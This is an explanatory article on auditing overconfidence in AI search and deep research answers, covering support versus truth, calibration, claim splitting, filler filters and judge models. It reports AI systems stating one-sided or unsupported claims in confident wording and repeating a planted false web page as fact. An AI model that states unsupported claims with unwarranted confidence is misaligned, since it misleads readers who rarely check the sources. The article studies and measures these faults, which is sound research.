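# Measuring overconfidence in AI search and deep research answers, statement by statement

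## What it means for a cited answer to be overconfident

AI search engines, such as Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, answer questions in prose and link to web pages as evidence. Deep research agents, which several companies offer, do the same but work for longer and return a report. Both tend to write smooth, firm prose, often firmer than the linked pages justify. An answer is *overconfident* when its *stated confidence* (how sure the wording sounds, or the number the model gives when asked how sure it is) is higher than some chosen standard warrants. Choosing the standard is much of the difficulty, since researchers have used at least four and the same sentence can be overconfident by one but not by another.

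Many people read such answers, often without having asked for one. Google says its AI Overviews have an audience of more than 2 billion. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026. They got an overview for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. The average overview made about 13 factual claims and linked to about 8 pages, so checking one overview properly takes a fair amount of work.

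### From a question to a cited answer

An AI search engine passes the question to a retrieval system, which may be an ordinary search engine, and collects a handful of pages. It then puts the question and the text of those pages into a prompt, the instructions a language model receives, and the model writes a self-contained answer. The answer includes citations, usually small numbers, that each link a statement to a page. (A *statement* is the unit that researchers score, usually a sentence but sometimes a single claim taken from one.) In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) call the citation the "semantic glue" between answer and sources. A citation can fail to connect the two because nothing in this design forces the model to write only what the pages contain. The model also holds a great deal of information from its training, and some of it gets into the answer.

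A deep research agent searches in a loop. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such tools, the agent plans sub-questions, retrieves pages, reads them, updates its notes and repeats the cycle until it can write a report. A search returns only titles, addresses and short snippets, and the agent needs a separate action to open a page. So in each cycle it must choose the next query, which page to open next, and when to stop. The long report is the visible difference from AI search, but Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Deep Research* that the defining difference is the breadth of the search, typically 20 or more pieces of information gathered through 10 or more queries.

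Errors can enter at each stage, and the finished answer shows few signs of where. Retrieval can bring in a bad page. Google's early overviews advised people to put glue on pizza because the system had treated a sarcastic post as serious advice. Retrieval can also end too soon. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the full logs of search agents using a *judge model*, a language model that scores output in place of a human rater. On one set of 100 multi-step questions, an agent running on GPT-5-mini stopped before it had the necessary evidence 75 times. The same agent running on MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model, did so once, so early stopping seems to depend on the model rather than being inherent to search. Java and colleagues found that even purpose-built deep research systems covered only about half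 of the searches their tasks required. Readers can't see these gaps, because the answer reads the same whether the system found half the evidence or all of it.

A system can introduce errors as it writes the answer, some as small as one verb. One AI Overview collected by Xu and colleagues described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to the linked page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In long reports, the usual problem is filler. Yu and colleagues examined 100 reports from each of two deep research frameworks and found claims that the retrieved evidence did not support in 25 reports from one and 80 from the other. In 10 and 23 reports respectively, the agent had ignored a conflict between sources or relied too heavily on one of them. (GPT-5 was the judge and had also written the reports with the lower counts, so the gap between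 the frameworks is somewhat suspect.) A milder fault is *smoothing*, stating a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than mixed evidence allows.

The writing stage can also remove caution. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, found that tentative words such as "perhaps" were 40% less common in GPT-4o-mini's answers when the model searched the web than when it did not. Hedging varies by system, though. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compared AI answers with Reddit comments on the same queries and found that GPT-4o-mini hedged 21% less than the commenters, GPT-5 hedged about as much, and Reddit's own answer tool hedged 17% more.

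A system may also cite the wrong page for a correct sentence, or cite no page at all. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, reported on a Columbia study in which AI search engines were confidently wrong in over 60% of cases when citing news.

### Confident compared with what?

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC reporter Thomas Germain recounts writing a page on his own little-visited website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a South Dakota contest he had invented. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked. The ranking is false, even though the page fully supports it.

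*Support* is the extent to which the text of a source backs a statement, whether fully, partly or not at all. It is separate from truth, so a statement can also be true when its source doesn't support it. For queries such as "weather today", Google's overviews gave temperatures from a live data feed. Xu and colleagues' crawler fetched the linked pages later, often by hours, and the figures on them had changed by then. Their checker therefore marked the claims as unsupported or contradicted, though the temperatures may well have been right when Google gave them.

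Truth is an obvious standard for a cited answer because it is what readers ultimately care about. But checking it requires someone who knows the right answer, and for many of the questions people put to a deep research agent, nobody has it on file. Support is easier to check, because anyone who can read the answer and the cited page can see whether the page backs the claim. Citing a page also implies that the claim can be found there. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% were unsupported. The cited pages did not address 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other over 1.4%. The true rate may be lower, perhaps 5.3%, because the researchers could not read the social media and video pages that some overviews cited.

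If we judge a statement only by whether its source supports it, the hot-dog statement gets full marks, as does anything else repeated accurately from an unreliable source. If we judge only by truth, we miss correct answers that may rest on little evidence. In the test where GPT-5-mini so often stopped early, it answered 41 of the 100 questions correctly, but the judge found only 19 of its searches free of faults, so at least 22 correct answers came from faulty searches. Someone who graded only the answers would have had no reason to object to those 22, however firmly the agent had worded them.

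Neither standard is much use for a question like "Why should zoos exist?" No fact settles it, and a system could give ten true, well-supported sentences in favour of zoos and still mislead. For such questions, researchers assess balance instead. A *one-sided answer* is an answer to a debate question that does not contain both statements for and statements against. If it is also worded very confidently, that confidence is unwarranted, however good each sentence is. This standard fits only contested questions, because applying it to a settled one would reward a system for inventing a controversy. An answer can also meet the standard without being balanced, since one token sentence for the other side is enough to make it count as two-sided.

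The remaining standard is how certain the model itself is. Researchers estimate this from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, or from how often it gives the same answer when they ask again. By this standard, a model with middling confidence in a statement should use "probably" rather than "certainly". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines whether hedge words match internal confidence in this way. The hot-dog statement might well pass, because a model that found one clear page and nothing contradicting it could be quite certain. An answer can therefore meet this standard and still be wrong. Outsiders can rarely see those probabilities in a commercial product, so people who audit AI search from the outside mostly work with support and balance.

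### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and outcomes. If a system is well calibrated at the 80% level, about 80% of the claims it makes with that confidence are true. If only 60% are true, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, not of any single claim. One false claim made with 80% confidence is not evidence of bad calibration, because about one in five such claims should be false.

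People often confuse calibration with the ability to tell good claims from bad ones. A system that put 99% on all its right answers and 90% on all its wrong ones would sort them perfectly but still be very overconfident about the wrong ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting AI agents to report their confidence, and with all three, reported confidence was consistently higher than the agents' success rate. The numbers still helped identify which actions were more likely to fail, but they couldn't be used as probabilities without correction. The paper attributes the overconfidence to an agent's tendency to justify an action it has already committed to instead of criticising it. Web search appears to widen the gap between confidence and success, according to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026).

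A system can be well calibrated without being useful. For example, one that answered every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin and reported 50% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

Cited answers fit this scheme awkwardly because they usually express confidence in words rather than numbers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge AI explanations, treats "might", "perhaps" and "seems" as marks of low certainty, "likely" and "suggests" as medium, and "definitely" and "without doubt" as high. To measure calibration in an AI search engine's answers, evaluators have to turn such wording into a scale and decide whether a good outcome means a true statement or a supported one.

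Hedging affects whether people accept an answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers hedged every wrong turn in a shared task and no others. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed. This was the ideal case, because the hedges were placed by someone who already knew the answers. When the hedges instead followed an imperfect error detector, whose flags were right about 69% of the time, acceptance of the correct turns it flagged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. Adding "may" and "perhaps" to every statement therefore doesn't solve the problem, since misplaced hedges lead readers to reject correct information.

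### The study that turned a complaint into a measurement

A 2024 user study by Venkit and colleagues largely established overconfident wording as something to measure. It was published in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, as *Search Engines in the AI Era*. After a pilot with 3 people, the main study had 21 participants, mostly doctoral students, researchers and industry specialists. Each spent 90 minutes on a video call, thinking aloud while using Google and one of three AI search engines: Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat.

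In the first half of the session, participants asked technical questions from their own fields, where they could recognise a poor answer. In the second half, the researchers asked for their opinions on public controversies, then gave them questions that leaned with or against those opinions. For example, someone in favour of zoos might have to search for "Why should zoos not exist?"

The researchers sorted the complaints into 16 limitations, four each for the answer text, the citations, the sources and the interface. All 21 participants found citations that did not support the statements they were attached to. One participant said of a sentence that was true but missing from its cited source, "I don't know where it's even getting this information from." Nineteen objected to answers that gave only one side of a debate. Sixteen complained about the confident language, which one called the "God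 Voice". Another said, "It writes so confidently, I feel convinced without even looking at the source."

The study also found that participants hovered over an average of about 2 sources per query with the AI search engines, compared with 11.81 with Google. They clicked on roughly one source (between 0.76 and 1.29, depending on the engine), compared with 3.80 with Google. Part of the gap arises because the AI search engines displayed only 4.31 sources on average, so participants hovered over nearly half of them, and because people normally use Google by moving down a list of links. The figures show that readers of AI answers come into contact with far fewer sources, but they are weaker evidence that those readers have become careless.

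Comparing questions that matched participants' own views with questions that went against them is more informative, because the AI search engines were the same in both conditions. When a question matched their view, participants hovered over 1.08 sources and clicked on 0.48 on average, and the median number of clicks was zero. When it went against their view, they hovered over 2.95 and clicked on 1.72. (These last two figures follow the paper's table; its running text swaps them.) Participants checked sources least when the answer was most likely to please them, which is also when people are least likely to question a firm, one-sided answer.

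Twenty-one people is a small sample, and the statistical tests treat each person's many queries as independent, so the paper's very low p-values overstate how certain the results are. The participants were also experts who knew that researchers were watching, and the public probably checks less. A 2025 Pew Research Center study that Huang and colleagues cite suggests this, as it found that users clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. If almost nobody opens the source, readers have to judge the answer mostly by its wording.

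Venkit and colleagues drew 16 design recommendations from the 16 limitations, and built eight metrics for the recommendations they could measure from an answer and its sources. One metric, based on the complaint about confident language, counts overconfident answers. The researchers found it hard to say how much confidence is acceptable for any given question, so they count an answer to a debate question as overconfident if it is one-sided and gets the top score for confidence.

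*DeepTRACE*, by Venkit, Laban and colleagues, grew out of this work and applies the same definition to deep research agents. It was posted in 2025 and published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The team put 303 questions, most of them from the user study, to publicly available AI search engines and deep research agents, and reported less overconfidence in the deep research modes. Because the audit does not test whether answers are right, "overconfident" in its results means only that a one-sided answer is stated too confidently.

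## Capturing an answer and splitting it into statements

An audit needs a fixed copy of each answer, because an AI search engine may answer the same question differently the next time. For DeepTRACE, Venkit and colleagues saved the question, the answer text, its in-text citations, and the URL of each source.

The question's exact wording, the placement of citations and the addresses of the cited pages are all easy to lose. When the team asked GPT-5's deep research mode "why should we ban bottled water?", it argued for a ban, and when they asked why we should not, it argued against one. An auditor who had noted only "bottled water ban" could make little sense of either answer. Citations have to stay attached to their sentences because later steps compare the sources a sentence cites with the sources that support it. The addresses have to be saved separately because the citations in the paper's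 screenshots are small labels with a site's name, such as governmentprocurement.com, and copying the visible text would lose the page's address.

An auditor should also note the date and the exact product mode. Recording only "GPT-5" is not enough, because on DeepTRACE's questions its web search mode produced about 35 statements per answer and its deep research mode about 142. The auditor should save the source pages at the same time, because pages change, disappear or are behind paywalls. The weather pages in Xu and colleagues' study are a mild example.

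### Web page or programming interface

Venkit and colleagues wrote scripts that operated a web browser, put the audit's questions to nine products and modes, and saved the 2,727 answers. Answers can also be collected through an API (application programming interface), which a company offers so that other people's software can use its product. The researchers chose the browser because the APIs did not return all the elements they needed, and because they wanted to audit what ordinary users see rather than the performance of a particular model.

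This choice makes the audit hard to repeat. Each script fits the layout of one website, so every new product needs new scripts. More seriously, companies keep changing their products, and the results describe the products as of 27 August 2025. If someone repeats the audit and gets a different number, the product may have changed or one of the measurements may be wrong. Only rescoring the original saved answers can show which.

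In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) instead used APIs to query five commercial systems, under fixed names such as gpt-5.6-sol, and ran two open research agents on their own machines. Other researchers can query the same named models for as long as the companies offer them, and can keep running the open agents after those models are withdrawn, although the web that these systems search will have changed. But a model with a search tool may not behave like the consumer product built on it, so these results are weaker evidence about the answers people see when they use those products.

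### Sentences, facts and conclusions

DeepTRACE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement. Venkit and colleagues give a language model the question and the answer and instruct it to list the sentences without changing, skipping or reordering anything, and to leave the citation numbers in place. Copying the sentences word for word preserves qualifiers such as "may" and "in mice", but a single sentence can contain one claim that the source supports and another that it doesn't.

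Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with mixed sentences by using a smaller unit, the *atomic fact*, which they define as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. They found an average of 4.4 atomic facts in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. An answer's score is the share of its facts that a chosen source supports:

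score = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested it on short biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because these assumptions are roughly true there. They are much less realistic for a report on contested evidence, where the formula would give a researcher's job title the same weight as whether a drug works.

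Splitting also multiplies the number of statements. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 7.9 sentences but 34.7 atomic facts. There is no natural place to stop, so the count depends on the splitter's design. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) notes that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, and that further splitting could eventually produce "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites averages from 20.2 to 32.9 facts per biography, depending on the method. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) ran three splitters on the same 200 long answers; one extracted 5,198 claims and the others 10,032 and 10,686. Careful instructions may not be enough to control where a splitter stops. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared two prompts with the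 same worked examples but slightly different instructions. They split two test sentences in nearly the same way, so the examples probably mattered more.

The largest unit is a report's conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues extract only a report's main conclusions, with every hedge and limit attached, even a limit that appears only in the heading above. On one set of questions, they got about seven conclusions per report from both a system whose typical report had 1,800 words and one whose typical report had 4,900. By contrast, human annotators for *DEER* (2025), a test of deep research agents, found 728 claims in two reports. With so many claims, one overstated conclusion hardly changes the average, even if it is the only sentence a reader remembers. Counting only conclusions avoids that problem but misses errors in the supporting detail.

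### How splitting can create overconfidence

Consider an invented sentence: "The compound may slow memory loss in mice, but no trial has tested it in people."

If we copy the whole sentence as one statement, anyone scoring its confidence will see the "may" and both limits. But if the cited page reports the mouse result and doesn't mention human trials, the checker can only mark the statement as partly supported, without showing which half is unsupported.

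A careful splitter would divide it into two atomic facts, "The compound may slow memory loss in mice" and "No trial has tested the compound in people". A splitter that tries to make each fact as small as possible might return "The compound slows memory loss", "The effect was in mice" and "No trial has tested the compound in people". The writer never made the first of these claims, which drops both "may" and "in mice" and goes beyond the findings on the page. It would score high for confidence and low for support, so an audit would record overconfidence that the splitter had created.

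If we extract conclusions, the result depends on the sentence's role in the report. If the sentence is the report's answer to the question, we extract it whole, as one conclusion. If it is only a step towards a larger verdict, we don't extract it, so we never measure its confidence.

Real splitters make the same kind of mistake. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to run FActScore's splitting prompt on medical answers. One sentence told a patient that the doctors may recommend a specialist if the tests are rare or uncommon. The output included "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon". The splitter kept the "may" in the recommendation but dropped the "if", which turned a hypothetical into two statements of fact.

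A splitter can drop the scope of a statement even when every word in the extracted claim is accurate. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence describes John Smith's support for government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. A splitter shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might then find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though this doesn't contradict the original sentence.

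Deep research answers often summarise academic work, so losing the hedges in that work could affect many of their statements. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found hedges in nearly all articles in most fields. Exceptions included a mathematics journal, whose formal results may not need them.

### Keeping the hedges and the scope

One remedy is to put some context back after splitting. Suppose an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Without the word "footballer", that statement can match evidence about a different Ann Jansson. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose the *molecular fact*, a statement that has one clear meaning when read alone and includes as little added context as possible. Here, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough, and adding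 her birth date and club would make the claim harder to verify because many pages that confirm the medal won't mention them.

The researchers tested the effect of adding too much context to a claim by having a model write articles that supported the original fact but left out a detail introduced with the context. With a loose prompt for adding context, 13.4% of claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% with a stricter prompt. The researchers then read the affected claims and judged that 72.5% of those from the loose prompt and 43.8% of those from the stricter prompt contained too much, so some of the changes had other causes.

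Liu and colleagues keep the context but score it separately. From "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", their system extracts a core fact about the population and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the answer loses one unit out of three instead of the whole claim. This works well for "in mice" but less well for "may", which describes how sure the writer is rather than when or where the fact holds.

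The simpler remedy is to forbid rewriting. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that copies claims exactly, including implausible ones, so that the model doesn't correct them. *DecMetrics* (2025) explains that if a splitter corrects a wrong birth date, the answer's score goes up even though the answer was wrong. *Nomad* (2026) keeps the full sentence around each claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) lets the model split sentences but requires it to keep words such as "alleged" and "suggested". It checks the result against a list of 27 reporting verbs, so the check can't detect when a qualifier such as "in mice" is dropped.

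To find out whether lost context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and check whether the verdicts differ. A vague claim can still pass. For example, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount doesn't need to describe the court further, because only one court fits.

### How much the choice of splitter changes the score

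*MedScore* reports the clearest experiment. It took 300 medical questions from Reddit that doctors had answered, and used a language model to expand the doctors' replies into chatbot-style answers. It then split these answers into claims in three ways and gave the claims to the same checkers. The three methods were FActScore's prompt, which aims for atomic facts; MedScore's own prompt, which keeps conditions attached; and VeriScore, an extractor that returns only claims it classifies as verifiable.

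| Splitting method | Claims per answer | True according to GPT-4o | True according to a medical model | Supported by the doctor's reply | Supported by medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 94% | 94% | 65% |

With GPT-4o as the checker, the same answers score 32% or 82% factual, depending on the method used to split them into statements. Much of the gap comes from fragments that no reference work could confirm, such as "I spoke to your doctor", which GPT-4o tends to mark as false. Statements that lose their conditions in the splitting also contribute. In claims from three answers, two annotators judged 17 of FActScore's 75 incomplete, 4 of MedScore's 39, and none of VeriScore's 10. Three answers are too few for precise error rates, but the factuality scores cover almost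 the whole set of answers.

VeriScore's high average leaves out 44 of the 300 answers because the method found no claims in them. There is also no fixed correction for converting one method's score into another's. On a second set of answers, which people had written on Yahoo, MedScore's claims scored 82% and VeriScore's 78% with GPT-4o as the checker. Losing a condition from a claim doesn't always lower the score. Huang and colleagues found that a checker sometimes accepted an overly general claim because so many documents seemed relevant to it.

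Splitters do much better on plain factual prose. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers, including biographies, and found one factual error and 13 claims that a reader couldn't understand without the surrounding text. These answers are easy to split, though, because biographies contain few conditional sentences.

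It isn't clear that splitting helps a good checker. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when it checked atomic facts instead of whole claims, but the cost was two to four times as high. Liu and colleagues got a similar result with newer models on short claims that came with their evidence. Checking whole claims scored 86.2 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, while the three splitting methods scored between 81.1 and 85.9. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a gain from splitting on one dataset when each piece had its own matching evidence, but almost none when every piece came with the same evidence as the whole claim.

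Copying sentences word for word is the safer default for measuring overconfidence, because the hedge is part of what an auditor wants to score. Splitting is worth the risk when a sentence joins two claims that need different evidence, but each part should keep the hedges and qualifiers that apply to it, such as "may" or "in mice".

### The filter for filler

DeepTRACE's splitting prompt also has the model label each sentence as a core statement or as filler, such as "That's a great question!" Venkit and colleagues define anything related to the answer as core, which almost always includes sentences with citations, and only empty introductions, conclusions and the like as filler. The share of core statements is one of the eight metrics. The labels also affect another metric, the rate of unsupported statements, because it counts only core statements. In the paper's worked example, six of an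 answer's seven statements are core and one of those six has no support, so the rate is one in six.

The filter removed between 15% and 25% of statements from the AI search engines' answers. Among the deep research agents, it removed 12.5% of GPT-5's statements and 87.6% of Gemini's. Gemini's answers averaged 23.9 statements, so only about three per answer were left, and its published rate of 53.6% unsupported was calculated from those. For the same answers, the rate would be about 7% if the removed statements were included in the total but not counted as unsupported, and about 94% if they were counted as unsupported.

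The Gemini result is also hard to reconcile with the instructions, because nearly nine-tenths of a research report would have to be empty introductions and conclusions. Venkit and colleagues take the low share to mean that the reports don't really answer the question. But the model may have applied a stricter rule than the written one, or the browser scripts may have missed part of the text. The Gemini reports in Singha Roy and colleagues' study were typically nearly 5,000 words long, far more than 24 sentences normally contain, although they came from a later version and answered different questions. The DeepTRACE team checked its judge model against human raters for confidence and support, but published no such check for the filter.

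In the same results table, the percentages of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100 for three of the seven systems (GPT-5 deep research, GPT-5 web search and You.com's ARI). Two separate measurements are very unlikely to do that three times by chance. The unsupported rates for these systems may be the share of statements that the filter removed, and they need checking before anyone relies on them.

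Other audits handle irrelevant material differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Min and colleagues labelled some facts irrelevant but kept them in the denominator, and Perplexity's biographies scored 71.5% to ChatGPT's 58.3%. If we use the published label shares to recalculate the scores without the irrelevant facts, they rise to about 85% and 65%, and Perplexity's lead grows from 13 points to 21. Perplexity gains more because it often included search results that had little to do with the person.

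A filter that removes cautious sentences is the worst kind for a study of overconfidence. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) extracts only concrete, verifiable findings from reports, and a companion prompt returns nothing for a paragraph that contains only vague or speculative language. That is reasonable for catching invented facts, but if a report hedges half of its findings and the filter drops those, the remaining findings will all look confident.

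Even people find it hard to decide which sentences to count. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.44 when they first practised. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.72 by the last round. An audit should therefore publish the number of statements before and after filtering, so that readers can recalculate its percentages with the filler included.

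## Scoring how confident a statement sounds

After listing the statements, an auditor scores how sure each one sounds. The score should depend only on the wording, so "The compound slows memory loss" gets the same score whether or not the compound works. The scores can come from a judge model, a smaller model trained on human ratings, or people. The auditor can also ask the model that wrote the answer how likely each claim is to be true, but that estimate may differ a lot from how sure the sentence sounds to a reader.

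### DeepTRACE's confidence prompt

DeepTRACE (Venkit et al.) gives a judge model the question and the answer and asks it to choose one of five labels, from "Strongly Not Confident" (1) to "Strongly Confident" (5). The paper's appendix includes the prompt, but it needs repairs before anyone reuses it.

The prompt requires one label for the whole answer but defines each label by the language "in this sentence". If an answer opens with a firm verdict and closes with a paragraph of caveats, no single label is right, and the instructions don't specify which part should count. The problem is worse for long deep research reports, which usually contain some hedging. That hedging may keep a report out of the top category even if its main conclusion is as firm as a short answer's.

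The definitions also combine clarity and confidence. The top label is for language that is "very clear and confident", and the bottom one is for language that is neither. The two qualities often go together, but none of the five labels fits a sentence that has only one of them. For example, "There is a 30% chance that the drug works" is clear but doesn't express confidence that the drug works, while a sentence full of jargon can be dogmatic but hard to follow.

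According to the paper, the prompt gives the judge examples of phrases that express each level of confidence, but the printed prompt contains none. The 2024 study by Venkit and colleagues has the same description and the same printed prompt. Either the researchers used a fuller prompt or the description is wrong. A judge model given only the printed text has to set its own boundary between "fairly confident" and "very confident".

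### Where the 0.72 comes from

To check the judge, two people rated the confidence of 100 answers. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.72 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). A similar check on 100 judgements of whether a source supports a statement gave a correlation of 0.62.

Both figures first appeared in the 2024 study, with the same sample sizes, when the default judge was GPT-4o. DeepTRACE reports them again but names GPT-5 as its default judge. According to the appendices of both papers, the comparison used GPT-4. The simplest explanation is that the team carried the figures over. If so, the team has published no check of GPT-5's confidence scores against people. The 100 answers can't have included deep research reports, because the 2024 study covered only three AI search engines.

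The change of judge could matter. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* compared the scores of eight judge models with human ratings of 800 texts, using a different prompt from DeepTRACE's. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.639 with the human ratings, and GPT-5's had 0.554. The best judge was Gemini-2.0-Flash, an older and cheaper model, at 0.680.

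A correlation also can't show whether the judge consistently scores too high, which is the error that would do DeepTRACE the most harm. Suppose people gave a set of answers scores from 1 to 4 and the judge scored each one a point higher. The correlation would be perfect, but DeepTRACE calls a one-sided answer overconfident only if it scores 5, so the judge would report overconfidence where the people saw none. Neither paper reports how often the judge and the raters agree that an answer deserves a 5, which would be more useful. In the 2024 study, more than 90% of Perplexity's answers got the top score, so for some systems the overconfidence result depends almost entirely on how the judge separates 4s from 5s.

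### Human raters and trained scorers

People disagree about how confident a text sounds. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), 14 coders rated texts from 0 ("not at all assertive") to 10 ("extremely assertive"). Individual coders' ratings correlated with the average rating at 0.50 to 0.81, with a mean of about 0.70. A judge that scores 0.72 therefore does roughly as well as one typical person, though the two studies used different texts. Venkit and colleagues don't report how well their two raters agreed with each other.

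Before language models could act as judges, researchers often measured certainty by counting hedges. Pei and Jurgens (2021) tested this method in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*. They collected about 2,200 scientific findings from news stories and abstracts. Trained annotators rated the certainty of each finding on a six-point scale, and their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of hedges correlated with the ratings at only 0.55.

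Counting hedges fails partly because a sentence can express doubt without one, as in Pei and Jurgens's example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". Counting also treats all hedges alike, though they differ in what they qualify. Sentences that expressed doubt about whether something happens at all tended to get much lower certainty ratings, while vagueness about a quantity, as in "approximately 250 individuals", made little difference.

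Pei and Jurgens then trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict the ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings on the full test set and 0.57 on a random sample of findings. The trained model did not transfer well to other kinds of text. When Ghafouri and colleagues ran it on persuasive essays, newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and AI-written explanations, its squared error was between 1.56 and 2.31, compared with 0.83 on scientific findings, which it was trained on.

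Ghafouri and colleagues wanted a scorer that would work across subjects, so they drew their 800 texts equally from those five kinds of writing. Their best original scorer, a version of GPT-4o trained on the coders' ratings, had less than half the error of earlier scorers. Scoring new kinds of text remained hard. When they trained the scorer on four of the sources and tested it on the fifth, its average error was about 1.08. If they had scaled the ratings to a variance of 1, as "standardised" error usually implies, a scorer that always guessed the average rating would get about 1. An open-weight Llama model added in March 2025 did somewhat better, at 0.87.

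They also surveyed 467 Americans, who rated explanations that GPT models had written in an original, a less assertive and a more assertive version. The rank correlation between the scorer's ratings and the respondents' was 0.59 across all versions, but only 0.05 among the less assertive ones. The scorer could separate hedged explanations from firm ones, but its ranking of the hedged explanations barely matched people's.

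Researchers have since mostly moved to prompting general-purpose models. On the same 800 texts, Gemini-2.0-Flash had an error of 0.64 with no training on the ratings, compared with about 0.72 for the trained GPT-4o. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) combined several judge models and got a correlation of 0.845 with human ratings of hedged statements. An open-weight trained scorer, such as the Llama one, is still attractive for audits that may be repeated, because the auditor can keep a copy indefinitely. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had to find a new judge because Google was retiring Gemini-2.0-Flash.

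### Hedge words as probabilities

Many of the newer judge prompts ask for a score between 0 and 1 and tie it to a survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider, in which people stated the probability that they took common phrases to express. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* had Gemini-2.0-Flash score 110 sentences for each of 16 phrases. Seven of them show how closely the judge's averages follow the survey:

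| Phrase | Median answer in the survey | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Very good chance | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Likely | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| About even | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probably not | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Highly unlikely | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The averages don't show how much scores vary between sentences with the same phrase. They also cover only sentences with a standard hedge, and real prose is harder to score. With Gani and colleagues' prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores had a correlation of 0.884 with the survey on 300 short sentences, but 0.629 with human ratings on 759 longer texts. The short test was fairly easy because the prompt already ranks several of the phrases.

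Their prompt scores one statement at a time, as an audit needs, and includes eleven worked examples. Some of these examples would cause trouble in an audit of AI search because they treat a probability as a measure of confidence. One sentence says there is "little chance" that anyone other than the novelist José Maria Arguedas directed a certain film. That is a firm claim that Arguedas directed it, but the example scores it 0.129, near the bottom of the scale. Similarly, someone who writes that a vaccine is "highly unlikely" to cause a disease sounds sure, yet the table scores the phrase 0.05.

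The examples also seem to mix two scales. A short sentence with "probably" gets 0.689, in line with the survey, while a sentence from a scientific text with "likely" gets 0.267, even though people in the survey gave both words a median of 0.70. The prompt also gives the maximum score to any response that declines to answer, including "not enough information". In an audit, this would count some of the most cautious statements as the most confident, though it may suit a test that permits "not enough information" as an answer.

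### A plain sentence with no hedge

A plain statement, such as "The compound slows memory loss in mice," contains no hedge and no emphasis. Plain statements are so common that how they are scored matters a great deal. Pei and Jurgens cite an earlier study in which annotators marked 87% of the material as very certain.

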